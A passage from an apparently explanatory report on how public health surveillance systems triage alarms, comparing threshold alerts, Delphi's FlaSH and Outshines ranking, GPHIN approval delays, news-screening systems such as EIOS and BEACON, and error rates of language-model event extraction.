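The health departments were mainly interested in large events, so the team began requiring more than 16 calls for an alarm. This rule would have cut the earlier 85 alarms to seven. Over roughly the next year, the system produced one alarm, which was also false. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that the system could now miss a smaller poisoning. Nobody found any contamination during the study, so there is no way to know whether the system would have caught a real case, with or without the new rule.

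The largest of the 85 alarms, with 34 calls, came on the day in September 2008 when the remains of Hurricane Ike struck the city. It was false as a warning about water, but the surge in calls was very likely real, so whether an alarm counts as false depends partly on what the reviewer is looking for.

### How English staff assess an alarm

England's procedure for sorting alarms dates from preparations for the 2012 London Olympics. The Health Protection Agency, a predecessor of Public Health England, was testing nearly 4,000 signals a day, according to its *Syndromic Surveillance Report* (2013). The agency considered a list of unexplained alarms of little use to the people running the response, so staff assessed the alarms before a daily bulletin went out at 3pm. The bulletin showed a statistically significant rise in amber, and in red only if staff judged that the rise might matter to public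 health.

Public Health England kept the procedure after the Games. In the first stage, an analyst answers four questions and scores each from 0 to 3:

- How large is the excess?
- Is this a repeat of a recent alarm?
- Are several surveillance systems showing it at once?
- Does it run against the national trend?

If the first-stage score is high enough, the analyst usually brings in a consultant epidemiologist for the second stage. The consultant considers whether the rise is unusual for the season, clustered in an unexpected place, concentrated in one age group or accompanied by more severe illness. The outcome is "Alert", "Monitor" or "No action". Alarms that became Alerts averaged 6.8 out of 12 in the first stage, compared with 5.0 for those that led to no action, but some low-scoring alarms also became Alerts.

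Besides the 62 Alerts, staff chose to monitor 380 alarms, so fewer than 0.7% of alarms led to either an Alert or monitoring. Nearly all the sorting happened in the first stage. Second-stage answers exist for only about 570 alarms, or roughly five a week, a workload one consultant can manage. However, if a real event is dismissed in the first stage, the consultant never sees it.

Analysts also added events by hand, for instance after noticing an odd change in a chart that hadn't crossed a threshold. These additions made up about 0.1% of the records, or around 70, which is about as many as the Alerts. Lake and colleagues don't report how many of them proved important.

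During the COVID-19 pandemic, England used the same colours to rate 316 local authorities each day, but a red rating no longer meant that a person had judged the rise in cases important. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) explains that an area turned red automatically if its cases passed the threshold on two of the latest 14 days, or were above the expected number on 12 of them. Local health teams interpreted the ratings alongside what they knew about outbreaks in schools and workplaces. In late summer 2020, red areas got priority for extra testing and contact tracing.

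The method at first adjusted for the number of people tested. In March 2021 secondary school pupils began regular rapid testing, and the number of tests rose sharply. When it fell back about a week later, the share of positive tests rose and more areas turned red. Simms and colleagues concluded that the swings in testing were causing these changes, and the agency switched to case counts alone. In their example, the area went from red back to green.

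### A model trained on the reviewers' decisions

Lake and colleagues tried to teach a computer to make the English staff's decisions. They used 25 features of each alarm, including the symptom, the region and the scores from both stages of assessment, and tested five related models. The one they recommended, naive Bayes, starts with how common each decision is and multiplies this by how often each feature went with that decision in the past:

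*P*(decision | features) ∝ *P*(decision) × *P*(feature 1 | decision) × *P*(feature 2 | decision) × …

The model is "naive" because it treats the features as unrelated once the decision is known, so it can count overlapping evidence twice. The researchers randomly split the records into ten parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other nine.

| Staff decision | Model: Alert | Model: Monitor | Model: No action |
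|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| Monitor | 42 | 269 | 69 |
| No action | 30 | 469 | 66,564 |

The model agreed with the staff on 99.1% of alarms, but answering "No action" every time would have agreed on 99.3%. It identified 32 of the 62 Alerts. If Alert and Monitor count as one category, it found 365 of 442, or 83%. It would have reduced the list from 67,505 alarms to 864, and staff had acted on 42% of those. It would have missed 77 alarms that staff had wanted to pursue, including eight Alerts. Another of the five models was correct on 85% of the alarms it labelled Alert, but found only 11 of the 62.

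These results don't show that a model could replace the first stage. The model's most informative features included whether the analyst had called in a consultant and the score the consultant then gave, so its inputs already indicated which alarms had caught someone's attention. The random split may also have inflated its measured performance, because repeated alarms about one event could fall in both the training and the test data.

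The training labels are a deeper problem. Lake and colleagues point out that the labels record what staff decided, which may not have been correct. Only 592 of the 67,505 alarms had a recorded decision, and the researchers treated each blank as "No action". If staff consistently made the same mistake, such as dismissing small rises from a region with faulty data, the model would learn it and its test score would not reveal it. The 83% measures agreement with past reviewers, and nobody knows what share of outbreaks it represents.

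Lake and colleagues proposed using the model as an aid, especially for training new staff, rather than to make decisions. An analyst would see something like "1% Alert, 3% Monitor, 96% No action". They also recommended retraining the model regularly, with less weight given to old decisions, and stressed that a new disease might not resemble anything in the records.

### What UKHSA does now

The English service has grown since then, but people still assess its alarms. *From Fax to Secure File Transfer Protocol* (Elliot, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that UKHSA analyses more than 200,000 patient contacts each working day and assesses more than 50 statistical alarms. The live system still uses the statistical methods developed for the 2012 Olympics. Elliot and colleagues discuss machine learning as part of the service's future but don't describe a model like Lake's in daily use.

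About ten people run the service, according to Smith, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *The Development and Growth of the English National Real-Time Syndromic Surveillance Program*. It now has six data feeds, including ambulance calls and online health assessments. Staff have learned to expect the data to show a general rise in vomiting caused by norovirus, but not a small local stomach outbreak, whatever threshold they use.

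Public reports interpret the alarms instead of listing them. For the last week of August 2026, the *Syndromic surveillance summary* (2026) reported that calls and online assessments for diarrhoea were above the expected seasonal level, but that small increases in asthma and breathing difficulty were normal for the time of year.

### Should an alarm system try to catch everything?

Lake and colleagues prefer a model that finds more of the important alarms, even if it raises more false ones. They accept a modest amount of unnecessary investigation because the system's purpose is to detect outbreaks. Analysts can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but they can't investigate an outbreak that no one has noticed.

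A few days can matter a great deal in an outbreak. Haas and colleagues recount that a nursing hotline in Milwaukee began to receive far more calls about diarrhoea on 2 April 1993, but the city didn't tell people to boil their water until 7 April. The parasite *Cryptosporidium* had contaminated the supply, and the outbreak affected more than 400,000 people. If a first look at an alarm takes five minutes, staff would spend roughly 90 hours reviewing alarms for each Alert at the English rate of one Alert in about 1,100 alarms. That work would be worthwhile if even a small fraction of Alerts gave early warning of an outbreak like Milwaukee's.

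The argument assumes that staff read every alarm. If they can't, and they choose which to read at random, the sensitivity of the whole system is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of alarms they read. Suppose staff monitoring the same 10,000 streams can read 20 alarms a day. At the loosest threshold, they read about a fifth of the 102 alarms and find 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%, of the real outbreaks. At the middle threshold, they read all 11 alarms and find 53%, more than three times as many.

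So higher sensitivity is justified only as long as staff can investigate the alarms it produces. Cincinnati's new rule fits this reasoning, since Haas and colleagues note that someone is more likely to investigate each alarm when there are fewer of them. In 2019, much of the US system produced far more alarms than staff could investigate. Some developers now measure the workload from false alarms. *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care* evaluates a system that searches doctors' notes for unusual patterns, both on this workload and on how early it detects an outbreak.

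Raising the threshold is a crude way to shorten the list, because it discards weak signals even on days when staff have time to read them. In an Ontario trial, alerts came with guidance instead. Delphi turned off its outlier alerts and then began ranking its data, so that reviewers could start with the most unusual values and stop when they ran out of time.

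## Does ranking unusual data work better than sending alerts?

A ranked list is most useful when nobody can predict how much a reviewer will have time to read. In the earlier example of 10,000 data streams, staff who could read 20 alarms a day found 16% of the real events with the loosest threshold and 53% with the middle one. If the software ranked all the streams by how unusual the day's count was and staff read the top 20, they would find about 61%. In effect, the list sets a new threshold every day to suit the time available. Ranking is therefore much better than a badly chosen threshold but only slightly better than a good one.

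The calculation assumes that a given score is equally unusual in every stream, which isn't true of real data. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon put much of its effort into this problem. Two professors founded the group in 2012, according to Federoff's *Delphi Group Uses Data To Forecast the Flu and Other Epidemics*. The group's monitoring system has gone through three versions since 2023.

### Two objections to alerts

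Joshi and colleagues first object that a threshold treats major and minor anomalies alike. If the threshold is 3, a count that scores 3.1 produces the same alert as one that scores 12, and a reviewer with 10,000 alerts can't tell which to open first.

They also object that alerts miss unfamiliar kinds of event, because engineers tune an alert system until its output matches what reviewers already expect. When a day's alerts are unremarkable, reviewers can't tell whether conditions were calm or the threshold was badly set.

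An alert system can address the complaint about major and minor anomalies by keeping each anomaly's score. Coletta and Zhou did something similar when they ranked CDC's alerts. Scores seem to be worth keeping. In the hospital study *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026), reviewers judged 66% of high-scoring alerts to be true, compared with 25% of low-scoring ones. Comparing scores across data streams is harder, because a score of 5 might be routine in a small county whose clinic reports in batches but extraordinary in a state total.

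Delphi tried grouping its alerts before it stopped using them. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that grouping hid important data because nobody knew in advance which grouping would be useful. For instance, deaths usually rise after cases, so combining the two kinds of alert can mislead. Reviewers went back to browsing charts by hand for 120 weeks, guided by intuition and the news. They missed events in smaller regions and in data that didn't appear first on the screen.

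### How FlaSH scores a count

Delphi's first ranking system, FlaSH ("Flagging Streams in public Health"), is the self-retraining detector from Joshi and colleagues mentioned earlier. It went into daily use in February 2023. It predicts each new count from the previous seven days and ranks the counts by how badly the prediction missed.

Old errors would distort the predictions, so FlaSH cleans the history first. It divides the history into waves at dates when the pattern changed across a state's counties, because data from a single county is too noisy. Within each wave, it replaces impossible values and any count at least three standard deviations from the average for its weekday. It then removes the usual weekly pattern and replaces any extreme values that remain. Finally, it fits a linear model to a small part of the cleaned history and uses the rest to measure how large the model's errors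 usually are.

FlaSH next has to make a miss in a small county comparable with a miss in a large one. It treats the predicted count as the expected number of cases in a population of *N* people and calculates

*k* = *P*(*D* > observed count), where *D* ~ Binomial(*N*, predicted count / *N*)

Suppose the model predicts 50 cases in a county of 100,000 people, but 65 are reported. If the prediction were right, there would be about a 2% chance of more than 65 cases, so *k* is about 0.02. The model may often be this wrong, so FlaSH compares *k* with past values from all the counties in the state. If 10% of those values were lower, *p* is 0.10, and the final score is |2*p* − 1| = 0.80. If only 0.5% were lower, the score is 0.99. Unusually high and unusually low counts both score close to 1.

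Thirteen Delphi members who worked with public health data then judged points in five streams of COVID-19 cases. The classifications from FlaSH and from DeepLog, a deep-learning method, each agreed with the majority 80% of the time, but DeepLog couldn't finish training on all 3,341 case streams within a day. FlaSH also did well on points that most of the experts wanted to investigate but that at least 40% of those experts said they would probably not have noticed unaided. It gave these points an average rank of 1.3, compared with 2.3 for DeepLog.

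The experts saw only points that at least one of the nine methods tested had ranked near the top, so the survey can't reveal events that every method missed. Some experts wanted to investigate fewer than two points on average, and others more than six, which is a good reason to let reviewers decide where to stop.

### Breaking a 14,000-way tie

A FlaSH score ranks a count against past values, so every count more extreme than all the values in its comparison group gets the same top score. These ties were manageable with a few thousand streams. By summer 2023, Delphi was receiving about 3.5 million data points a day, and this kind of scoring gave around 14,000 of them the top score.

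Joshi, Townes and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier Ranking for Large-Scale Public Health Data*, describe the replacement, Outshines ("Outliers in Hierarchical Networks"). It can rank the output of any method that scores one stream at a time. Delphi paired it with a simple prediction, a weighted average of nearby days in which a day *d* days away has weight *e*^(−*d*/2). The day before gets a weight of 0.61, and a day one week away gets 0.03. The method then calculates

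*φ* = |(error − median error) / standard deviation of errors| × log(length of history) × log(population)

The first part compares the error with the stream's usual errors. The other two give more weight to streams with more data and more people, because Delphi's experts considered outliers in those streams more important.

Outshines then uses geography to compare streams. Delphi's 4,270 regions form a hierarchy from counties up to the nation, and regions with the same parent are "siblings". For each group of siblings, Outshines records only the highest *φ* on each day of a four-week window. With 369 groups and 28 days, that gives up to 10,332 maxima for each indicator, such as the share of COVID-19 tests that are positive. A new point's score is the share of these maxima that its *φ* exceeds, reduced slightly for indicators with missing data.

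Outshines adapts extreme value analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a dataset instead of the typical ones. The standard technique takes the maximum of each week or month from one long series. Delphi's series were too short and changed too quickly for this, so Outshines takes the maximum across neighbouring regions on a single day.

Using maxima makes it harder for a badly modelled stream to dominate the list. If a county's clinic reports in bursts, its earlier bursts are already among the recorded maxima, and a new burst has to exceed them to reach the very top. Pooling all the groups also gives far more possible scores than one group's history. On the live data, the number of points tied for first fell from about 14,000 to about 21.

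The simple prediction's scores didn't match the experts' judgement for turning points or for trends longer than a week, but the experts preferred it to a more accurate method that took longer to run. The 2023 version was therefore probably better at finding sudden jumps than slow growth, such as an outbreak that grows steadily for a month.

The objection to tuning also applies to this system. Joshi and colleagues chose the prediction and the weights to suit what Delphi's experts wanted in summer 2023. The population weight makes an equally unusual error count about 1.7 times as much in the national figures as in a county of 100,000 people. Yet public health officials and other data users had worried that an automated system would overlook less populous regions. Joshi says in AIhub's *Interview with Ananya Joshi* (2025) that the team meets reviewers for five to ten minutes a week to find out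 whether the predictions need changing. Ranking can find a wider range of events than alerts written for particular patterns, but someone still has to define what counts as unusual.

### Do experts agree with the ranking?

Seventeen experts ranked selected outliers from real streams by importance. Outshines' ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with theirs, while no ranking method without Outshines exceeded 0.13. However, the test favoured Outshines because the researchers had chosen points to which it gave widely different scores, from the group that the older method placed at the top. The result shows that experts see a real difference between points high and low on Outshines' list, but 0.73 probably overstates its advantage in ordinary use.

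A one-week trial gives more direct evidence. Each day, reviewers examined ten random points from the older method's tied group and then the top ten from Outshines. They found four times as many events worth investigating in the Outshines list, and about four times as fast. A reviewer with too many alerts gets something close to a random draw from a huge tie, so this is the best available comparison of ranking with alerts. But the trial was short, reviewers always saw the Outshines points second, and it didn't test alerts sorted by a simple rule like Coletta and Zhou's.

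Few researchers directly test whether a list is in the right order, even in fields with the same problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reviews tools for screening warnings of cyberattacks. Most of the studies it covers measure whether the software classified warnings correctly rather than whether it put the important ones first.

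### From a list to a working interface

For 30 weeks, Delphi's reviewers used a basic prototype that showed a page of charts for the highest-ranked streams. The team then built a fuller interface in which each row of the list opens to show a map and a chart. A reviewer can add neighbouring regions to the chart, or the larger region that contains them, to check whether a jump is local. The reviewer then records the event's type and severity, and whether the flagged point was its source.

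Reviewers choose when to stop reading the list. Nobody required them to use the system for a set period, and they tended to keep reading as long as the recent rows seemed important.

The team added three features one at a time, starting with filters for data source, type of data and region. In Joshi, Gormley and colleagues' *Introducing FlaSH, Part 1* (2024), the reviewer Tina Townes recalls a week when a county in Puerto Rico had many anomalies from Monday to Wednesday. On Thursday she wanted to go straight to that county, but the old dashboard couldn't filter by place. The new filters also let reviewers hide sources that no one maintained any more, which had been producing high scores for no useful reason. Reviewers applied filters 2.75 times a day on average, usually with a single condition.

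Two summary panels came next, a national map and a breakdown by data source. They showed where high scores had clustered over the past week, and reviewers could use them to choose a filter. They could also group related events into a "meta-event", such as repeated spikes in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico.

The last addition dealt with revised data, because anomaly scores change when an agency changes a past count. A coloured strip under each chart shows the average score for each date across versions of the data, and a separate figure shows how much the scores have varied. A score that has stayed high through several revisions is more convincing than a new high score.

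### What does "54 times faster" mean?

Joshi and colleagues evaluated the interface over three months, with three to four weeks for each stage, and published their plan beforehand. Reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as when browsing by hand, and five times as many as with the prototype. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two before. *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data* (Joshi, 2025) gives the total as about 200 events a week from 15 million new data points, or one in 75,000.

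Delphi has published several figures for the gain from ranking, each with a different comparison.

| What reviewers used | Compared with | Reported gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten Outshines points, 2023 | Ten random points from the older method's tie | 4 times |
| Outshines list, 2023 | Volunteers browsing without a detector | 9.1 times |
| New interface | Ranked prototype | 5 times |
| New interface | Reviewers browsing an exploratory dashboard | 54 times |

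The 9.1 figure is hard to reconcile with the rates published beside it, 0.43 and 0.033 events a minute, because those rates differ by a factor of 13.

The abstract of the deployed system's paper calls the 54-fold gain an improvement on "traditional alert-based methods", but the comparison was with manual browsing. Reviewers had turned to browsing because the alerts were unusable, so the figure shows how much Delphi's working practice improved, but not how ranking compares with a well-run alert system. Dividing 54 by 5 suggests that the ranked prototype was already about 11 times as fast as browsing, similar to the 2023 result, and that the interface provided the remaining fivefold gain.

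Even the fivefold gain is uncertain. Delphi had only three data reviewers, and no comparison group kept using the old system. The reviewers could have become faster through practice, and some months contain more events than others. According to the 2025 account, the prototype wasn't used to document events for Delphi's data users, so reviewers may have had less reason to record everything they saw. One outbreak can also produce unusual counts in many counties, so the 49 recorded events may represent far fewer separate problems.

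Reviewers spent longer on each row as the team added features. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but it could equally mean that the rows took longer to understand. Joshi and colleagues also quote a reviewer's praise for the interface, and the quotations match a blog post by Townes, who co-authored the evaluation. Her complaints about endless scrolling concern an earlier FlaSH dashboard, so they are stronger evidence for adding filters than for replacing alerts.

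The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Reviewers made no corrections to their recorded events during the three months, compared with at least three over a similar period with the prototype. Joshi and colleagues take this as a sign of quality. But reviewers were recording events five times as fast, so corrections should have become more common if the error rate and the habit of checking had stayed the same. Either accuracy improved a great deal or reviewers had stopped going back to old records, and the number of edits is consistent with both. The team also re-examined the meta-events and found that they corresponded to notable public health events, which is better evidence but covers only the broad patterns.

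### Events further down the list

In about 14% of the events that reviewers recorded, the flagged point was near the source of the event but wasn't the source itself. In those cases, someone who forwarded the top of the list without checking it would have sent data users to the wrong figure. Because the flagged point was close to the source, the reviewers were able to find the source by looking at the surrounding data.

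They couldn't do this for the more common kind of error, events ranked too low for anyone to see. A ranked list may even encourage such misses. A reviewer who finds several dull events in succession may assume the rest are dull too and stop, although the next could be an outbreak that the algorithm scored too low. In the hospital study, a quarter of the low-scoring alerts were real. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the effort of classifying each event makes reviewers less likely to be anchored by the ranking, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

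Joshi told AIhub that the team planned to mix a handful of lower-ranked points into the list at random, to measure how often reviewers disagree with the ranking. This is a sensible check, but a small random sample reveals little about rare events. If reviewers looked at five such points a day for 60 days and found no events, the true rate among lower-ranked points could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. With 5 million points a day, that would allow up to 50,000 missed events a day. Taking the extra points from just below where reviewers usually stop would be more informative, because reviewers would read those rows next if they had more time.

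## How are news reports and public messages screened for emergencies?

Delphi's reviewers can rank only reported counts, but an outbreak may begin in a district that reports none. The first public sign may then be a paragraph in a local newspaper. Epidemiologists use the term event-based surveillance for the search through news, rumours and other unstructured reports. The Canadian government's *Event-based surveillance* states that the next pandemic is expected to start in a "hotspot" where health monitoring may be weak and information may be slow to come out.

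Some governments also conceal outbreaks because they fear the economic or political consequences. Until 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) could act only on official information. Since then the International Health Regulations, the main treaty on cross-border health threats, have allowed it to ask a government to verify an unofficial report.

### From an article to a signal

Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which began in the late 1990s, follows the usual steps. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) describes software that collects about 7,000 articles a day, mostly from the commercial news service Factiva. The software removes duplicates, adds metadata, and categorizes, translates and scores the articles for relevance. This eliminates about half. Analysts working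 in nine languages review the other 3,500 and publish 1,000 to 1,500 in a database. Before the pandemic, only five to ten a day reached the report that GPHIN emails to Canadian officials.

Each automated step can introduce mistakes. Duplicate removal that is too strict discards an update that differs from the previous day's story only in the number of deaths, while a filter that is too loose counts one agency story in ten newspapers as ten reports. Translation can turn a local name for a disease into an ordinary word. A relevance classifier has to separate a first report from a retrospective, an opinion piece or a story that uses a medical term figuratively, such as "Bieber fever". Locating an event is difficult because local papers rarely name their own country, and "Tripoli" could be in Libya or Lebanon.

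In some designs, the system publishes the highest-scoring articles immediately, suppresses the lowest-scoring ones and sends analysts only those in between. This saves a lot of reading, but nobody will notice a real outbreak if it is reported only in suppressed articles.

An article that passes this screening is called a signal, meaning it may describe a real event. According to *Global public health intelligence*, WHO staff then contact the national authorities through WHO's regional and country offices, and call the signal an "event" only after verifying it. This is the strongest check in the process because a health ministry can send someone to investigate on site. It is also the check most vulnerable to a government that wants to deny an outbreak, so a denial is less conclusive than a confirmation.

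### How many articles should a team read?

WHO's screening system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), gathers news, social media and other public sources and lets each agency set its own filters. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, evaluated how the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's national public health institute, was using EIOS in July 2023. Each weekday morning, one officer screened articles from 56 chosen sources and checked any signal against official sources. The officer then presented the signal at a daily meeting, where the team decided whether to report it.

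In two weeks the team reported 20 signals, 16 of them found through EIOS. The officers' filter gave them 1,138 articles to screen. A wider filter with more than 1,000 sources would have given them 35,546 and detected signals slightly earlier and with slightly better sensitivity. The paper reports a 35-fold increase in articles, but its totals differ by a factor of 31. At ten seconds an article, screening would take about 20 minutes a day with the narrower filter and nearly ten hours with the wider one. Even if the wider filter had caught all four remaining signals, the officers would have had to screen about 8,600 extra articles for each.

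The institute's narrow filter therefore looks like the right choice, at least while it has other sources to fall back on. But the 20 signals are only the ones the team knew about, so an outbreak that appeared in none of its sources doesn't count as a miss. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues also defined a measure of how many articles were hoaxes or artefacts of surveillance. They rated the data for it hard to collect, and did not include it in the seven measures they used.

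Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* that staff at South Korea's disease control agency read 99,945 articles between June and October 2023 and found 425 events, or one per 235 articles. The staff detected eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO listed them. Part of that lead is probably the time WHO spends on verification, so WHO may have first heard of the outbreaks before it listed them.

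Both evaluations predate EIOS version 2.0, which added artificial intelligence, new data sources and a more intuitive multilingual interface. Users received the new version in late September, and the old one was due to close by the end of the year, according to the November newsletter (EIOS, 2025). More than 110 WHO member states use the system, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. In Ghana, health, veterinary, environmental and disaster agencies use it together to verify and share signals.

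### Four places for the reviewer

EIOS leaves selection and verification to the agencies that use it. ProMED, an email and web service that began in 1994, relies on people for nearly everything. It lists 30 expert moderators in 24 countries, who produce the reports and add commentary. On its home page, ProMED advertises 5 to 20 verified events a day and contrasts this with "AI-driven systems". Its weakness is that it needs money to pay moderators. In its *Statement on the Future of ProMED*, the International Society for Infectious Diseases, which runs the service, acknowledged paying them late and warned of a temporary drop in the number of posts.

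Boston University and Boston Children's Hospital launched BEACON, the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis and Communications Network, in April 2025. *A BEACON for Novel Disease Threats*, by Bhadelia, Paschalidis and colleagues, describes it as a language model adapted to the field and combined with expert oversight. According to the blog post *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (2026), the developers trained the model on 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 31 languages, and separate software agents extract facts, rate the source's credibility, assess severity and urgency, and draft a report. Boston University says that analysts choose which reports to pursue and subject experts can edit the draft. BEACON's editors therefore start from the software's account and threat level, rather than from the original report as ProMED moderators do.

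| System | Main work of the software | Main work of people | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIOS | Collects, sorts and filters articles | Agency staff select and verify signals | The article stays in the system, but the agency reports nothing |
| ProMED | Distributes posts | Moderators find, check and explain events | No post |
| BEACON | Extracts facts, rates the threat, drafts a report | Analysts select, experts edit | No report |
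| GPHIN | Removes about half the articles, translates and scores the rest | Analysts select, a manager approves alerts | No alert, though subscribers can still search the database |

All four systems have people check reports before publication. The review panel contrasts them with fully automated systems such as HealthMap, which filter articles and put them directly on a map. The automated systems are faster and cheaper, but their users see more false positives.

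### Fifteen months without a GPHIN alert

When GPHIN's analysts saw something that might matter internationally, they emailed subscribers an alert with a link to one article. They had not fully verified the event or assessed its risk, and under WHO's guidance such a message would be a signal rather than an alert. By late 2020, about 980 people received these alerts, more than half of them outside Canada.

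The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021) found that GPHIN sent 887 alerts in 2009, the year of the H1N1 pandemic, and between 21 and 90 in most other years. In 2019 it sent one, on 24 May, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda, and it did not send another until August 2020. If alerts had continued at the 2015 to 2018 rate, subscribers would have received between 26 and 76 in the fifteen months between those two.

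According to the panel's final report, in early 2019 the agency moved the power to approve alerts from the analysts to senior management, up to a vice president. Managers gave no written instructions on how to get approval. Some senior leaders worried that foreign readers would take an alert for the Canadian government's official position, and a few people thought some past alerts had been premature. Yet some of the managers directly in charge of GPHIN could not tell the panel what alerts were for or who read them.

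The new approval rule may not explain the whole gap, because emails from early April 2019 still describe the change as pending. GPHIN had sent no alerts that year, though at earlier rates it would have sent roughly 5 to 15 by then. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) dates the change to 2018, which would resolve the discrepancy. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2020) reported another possible cause: in late 2018, managers had told the analysts to spend more time on domestic matters such as vaping. The rule and this instruction probably both contributed.

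The panel found three alerts that staff had recommended and managers had not sent. Staff withdrew the first because new information disputed the signal while the alert was awaiting approval, so the second check served its purpose. The second had become unnecessary because local health authorities had reported the event. A director general stopped the third and gave no reason. This third case is the best direct evidence that the approval step could hold back a sound warning, but the interim report doesn't identify the event, so readers can't tell whether it was real.

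COVID-19 is a weaker example of a screening failure than many accounts suggest. The analyst on duty at Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) found news of the Wuhan pneumonia at 10:30pm on 30 December 2019, and it went into the next morning's report to Canadian officials. The head of the Public Health Agency of Canada and the chief public health officer acted on 1 January. Managers did not refuse an alert, because the analysts never proposed one. BlueDot, a private Canadian monitoring company, and ProMED identified the outbreak on the same day as GPHIN, and the panel that reviewed GPHIN saw no evidence that it could have found the outbreak sooner. The analysts had also searched the previous months' articles for an earlier sign and found none.

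Agency officials and the Auditor General disagreed about whether GPHIN should have sent an alert anyway. The officials told the auditors that other international sources had already shared the news. The Auditor General replied, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the agency's own criteria called for an alert. GPHIN's daily report didn't go abroad, so its foreign subscribers received no email from GPHIN about the virus at that point. They had many other sources, so the practical loss was probably small, but it would have been greater with a less conspicuous outbreak.

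Analysts who expect a refusal, or don't know whom to ask, may stop proposing alerts, and a list of refused alerts would not include the ones they never proposed. The panel didn't establish that analysts had stopped proposing alerts, but it described significant distress among them and a "corrosive effect" that outlasted the rule.

Each extra approval lowers sensitivity unless the approver passes every real signal. If three people must agree and each independently passes 80% of real signals, only 51% get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This loss is justified when a false alarm does serious harm. A GPHIN alert, however, was an email to professionals who could check the report themselves, and it included a note about how far to trust the source.

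In autumn 2020 the agency wrote its first formal procedure for approving alerts. The analysts on shift consult a senior epidemiologist, then give a director a brief spoken justification. The panel suggested that the agency consider letting GPHIN's own manager approve alerts instead. It also noticed that when an alert proved false, the follow-up usually appeared in the daily report, which foreign subscribers didn't receive. Sending them that report would make a mistaken alert easier to correct and so less risky to send.

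### What language models get wrong

When a language model extracts events from an article, it can add errors of its own before an analyst sees the results. *Constructing event graph and mining critical paths of Ebola virus disease* measured this on WHO outbreak reports. Two reviewers identified 132 events in a random sample of 20 reports. The model extracted 118 events, of which 94 matched the reviewers' list and 24 didn't (80% precision), and it missed 38 that the reviewers had found (71% sensitivity). If a summary used five of the extracted events and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about a third of the time.

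The model also labeled how pairs of events were related, and its labels matched the reviewers' on 78 of 100 pairs. Most of its mistakes were labeling one event as the cause of another when it only came first. For instance, if a report mentions new cases and then a vaccination campaign, the model may label the cases as the cause of the campaign even though the text doesn't say so. WHO's reports are carefully edited, so local news would probably be harder to label correctly.

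Models are more likely to invent details when the source leaves something out. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, which reviews research up to 2024 on extracting facts from medical studies, found reports of models making up the number of participants. Models trained on randomised trials sometimes supplied trial details when given a paper about something else. Those models are now old, and the documents weren't outbreak news, but early outbreak reports have similar gaps. They often have no case count, confirmed disease or clear start date, and a model filling in a form that asks for these details may invent them.

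Test data can hide this problem. *Use of Large Language Models to Classify Epidemiological Characteristics* used both real social media posts about conjunctivitis and posts generated from templates, in which the outbreak's size, severity and setting were fixed in advance. The generated posts therefore have a known correct label for every field. But a person might write "half the nursery has pink eye", which gives no number, so the correct output for outbreak size is a blank.

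An analyst reading only the extracted summary can catch some errors more easily than others.

| Error | Visible without opening the source? |
|---|---|
| Wrong place | Sometimes, if the town and country don't match. A plausible namesake looks fine |
| Old event taken as new | Only if the summary gives the date of the event as well as the date of publication |
| Two events merged | Occasionally, if the total is strangely large or the dates conflict |
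| One event listed twice | Often, if both entries appear in the same list |
| Sequence taken as cause | The claim is visible, but its lack of support isn't |
| Invented detail | Rarely, because the detail usually fits the story |
| Missing event | No |

Confirming the outbreak with a health ministry won't necessarily expose these errors. The ministry may confirm a real cholera outbreak while an invented figure of 40 cases stays in the summary. The analyst has to check each important fact against the sentence it came from, which is quick if the system displays that sentence beside the fact. Someone still has to read the whole article to find events the summary left out.

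### Posts during a disaster

Messages posted during a hurricane are shorter, and the useful ones may be requests for rescue. CrisisSense-LLM, a language model from Texas A&M University, labels each social media post by the type of disaster, whether it is informative and what kind of humanitarian information it contains. The researchers tested it on already labelled posts from several disasters. Nobody has yet used the model during an active disaster, according to Texas A&M University's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026), which gives no error rates.

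A classifier with a perfect score on such a test could still let through false or outdated posts, because the labels describe what a post is about, not whether it is true. "Family trapped on roof, Oak Street" would be labeled a request for rescue even if the family had left the day before or never existed. A topic classifier would also have correctly labeled the topic of the Myanmar propaganda that entered GANNET's feed.

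Repeated posts make the problem worse by looking like confirmation. Suppose a rumour that a bridge has collapsed starts with a 10% chance of being true, and an eyewitness post is four times as likely to appear if the bridge is down as if it isn't. For *n* independent posts,

odds after *n* posts = (0.10 / 0.90) × 4ⁿ

One post raises the probability to 31%, three independent posts raise it to 88%, and five raise it to 99%. If four of the five only repeat the first, the probability stays at 31%, but a dashboard that counts posts would still show five.

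News monitoring systems also pass reports to one another, in longer chains. HealthMap takes in ProMED's reports, and GPHIN supplies about a fifth of the input to EIOS, so the same local article can reach an analyst through several respected systems.

Duplicate removal catches exact copies, and software can also group posts that share a photograph or most of their wording. It can then show the reviewer how many separate sources the posts appear to have, alongside the number of posts. A rumour that people retell in their own words will still appear to have several sources. To check a report of a collapsed bridge, a call to someone who can see it is more useful than any count of posts.

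## How are machine-made building damage maps checked before responders use them?

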